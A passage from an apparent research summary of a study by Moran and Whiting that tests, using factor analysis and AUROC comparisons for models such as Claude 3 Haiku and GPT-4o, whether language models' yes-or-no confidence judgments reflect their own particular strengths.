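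The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many related measurements. They assumed that each model rates every question on a hidden scale and answers yes if the rating passes its own threshold. If all the models used the same scale, a model with a higher threshold would answer no to some questions where one with a lower threshold answered yes, but the reverse would almost never happen.

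The replies came close to this pattern. One shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in the hidden ratings, and each of the others accounted for far less. Some of the remaining 45% is probably noise, because a model's replies give little information about its ratings when they are nearly all yes or nearly all no.

This shared factor partly reflects which questions are difficult. Its correlation with a similar factor for the models' accuracy was 0.59, but only 0.23 on questions where the models differed substantially both in confidence and in whether they were right.

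The average reply of all the models predicted whether a given model would be right at least as well as that model's own judgment did. For Claude 3 Haiku, the average had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the model's own replies, even though the researchers asked it 20 times. For GPT-4o, the values were 0.75 and 0.73. Asking other models can therefore improve on one model's confidence, but on these questions the AUROC was still far below 0.95.

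Moran and Whiting, whose study also covered law, math and science coding, conclude that the models' judgments do not significantly reflect their own particular strengths. The models made these yes-or-no judgments before answering, so the evidence does not rule out that a model's confidence in a finished answer contains information of its own.
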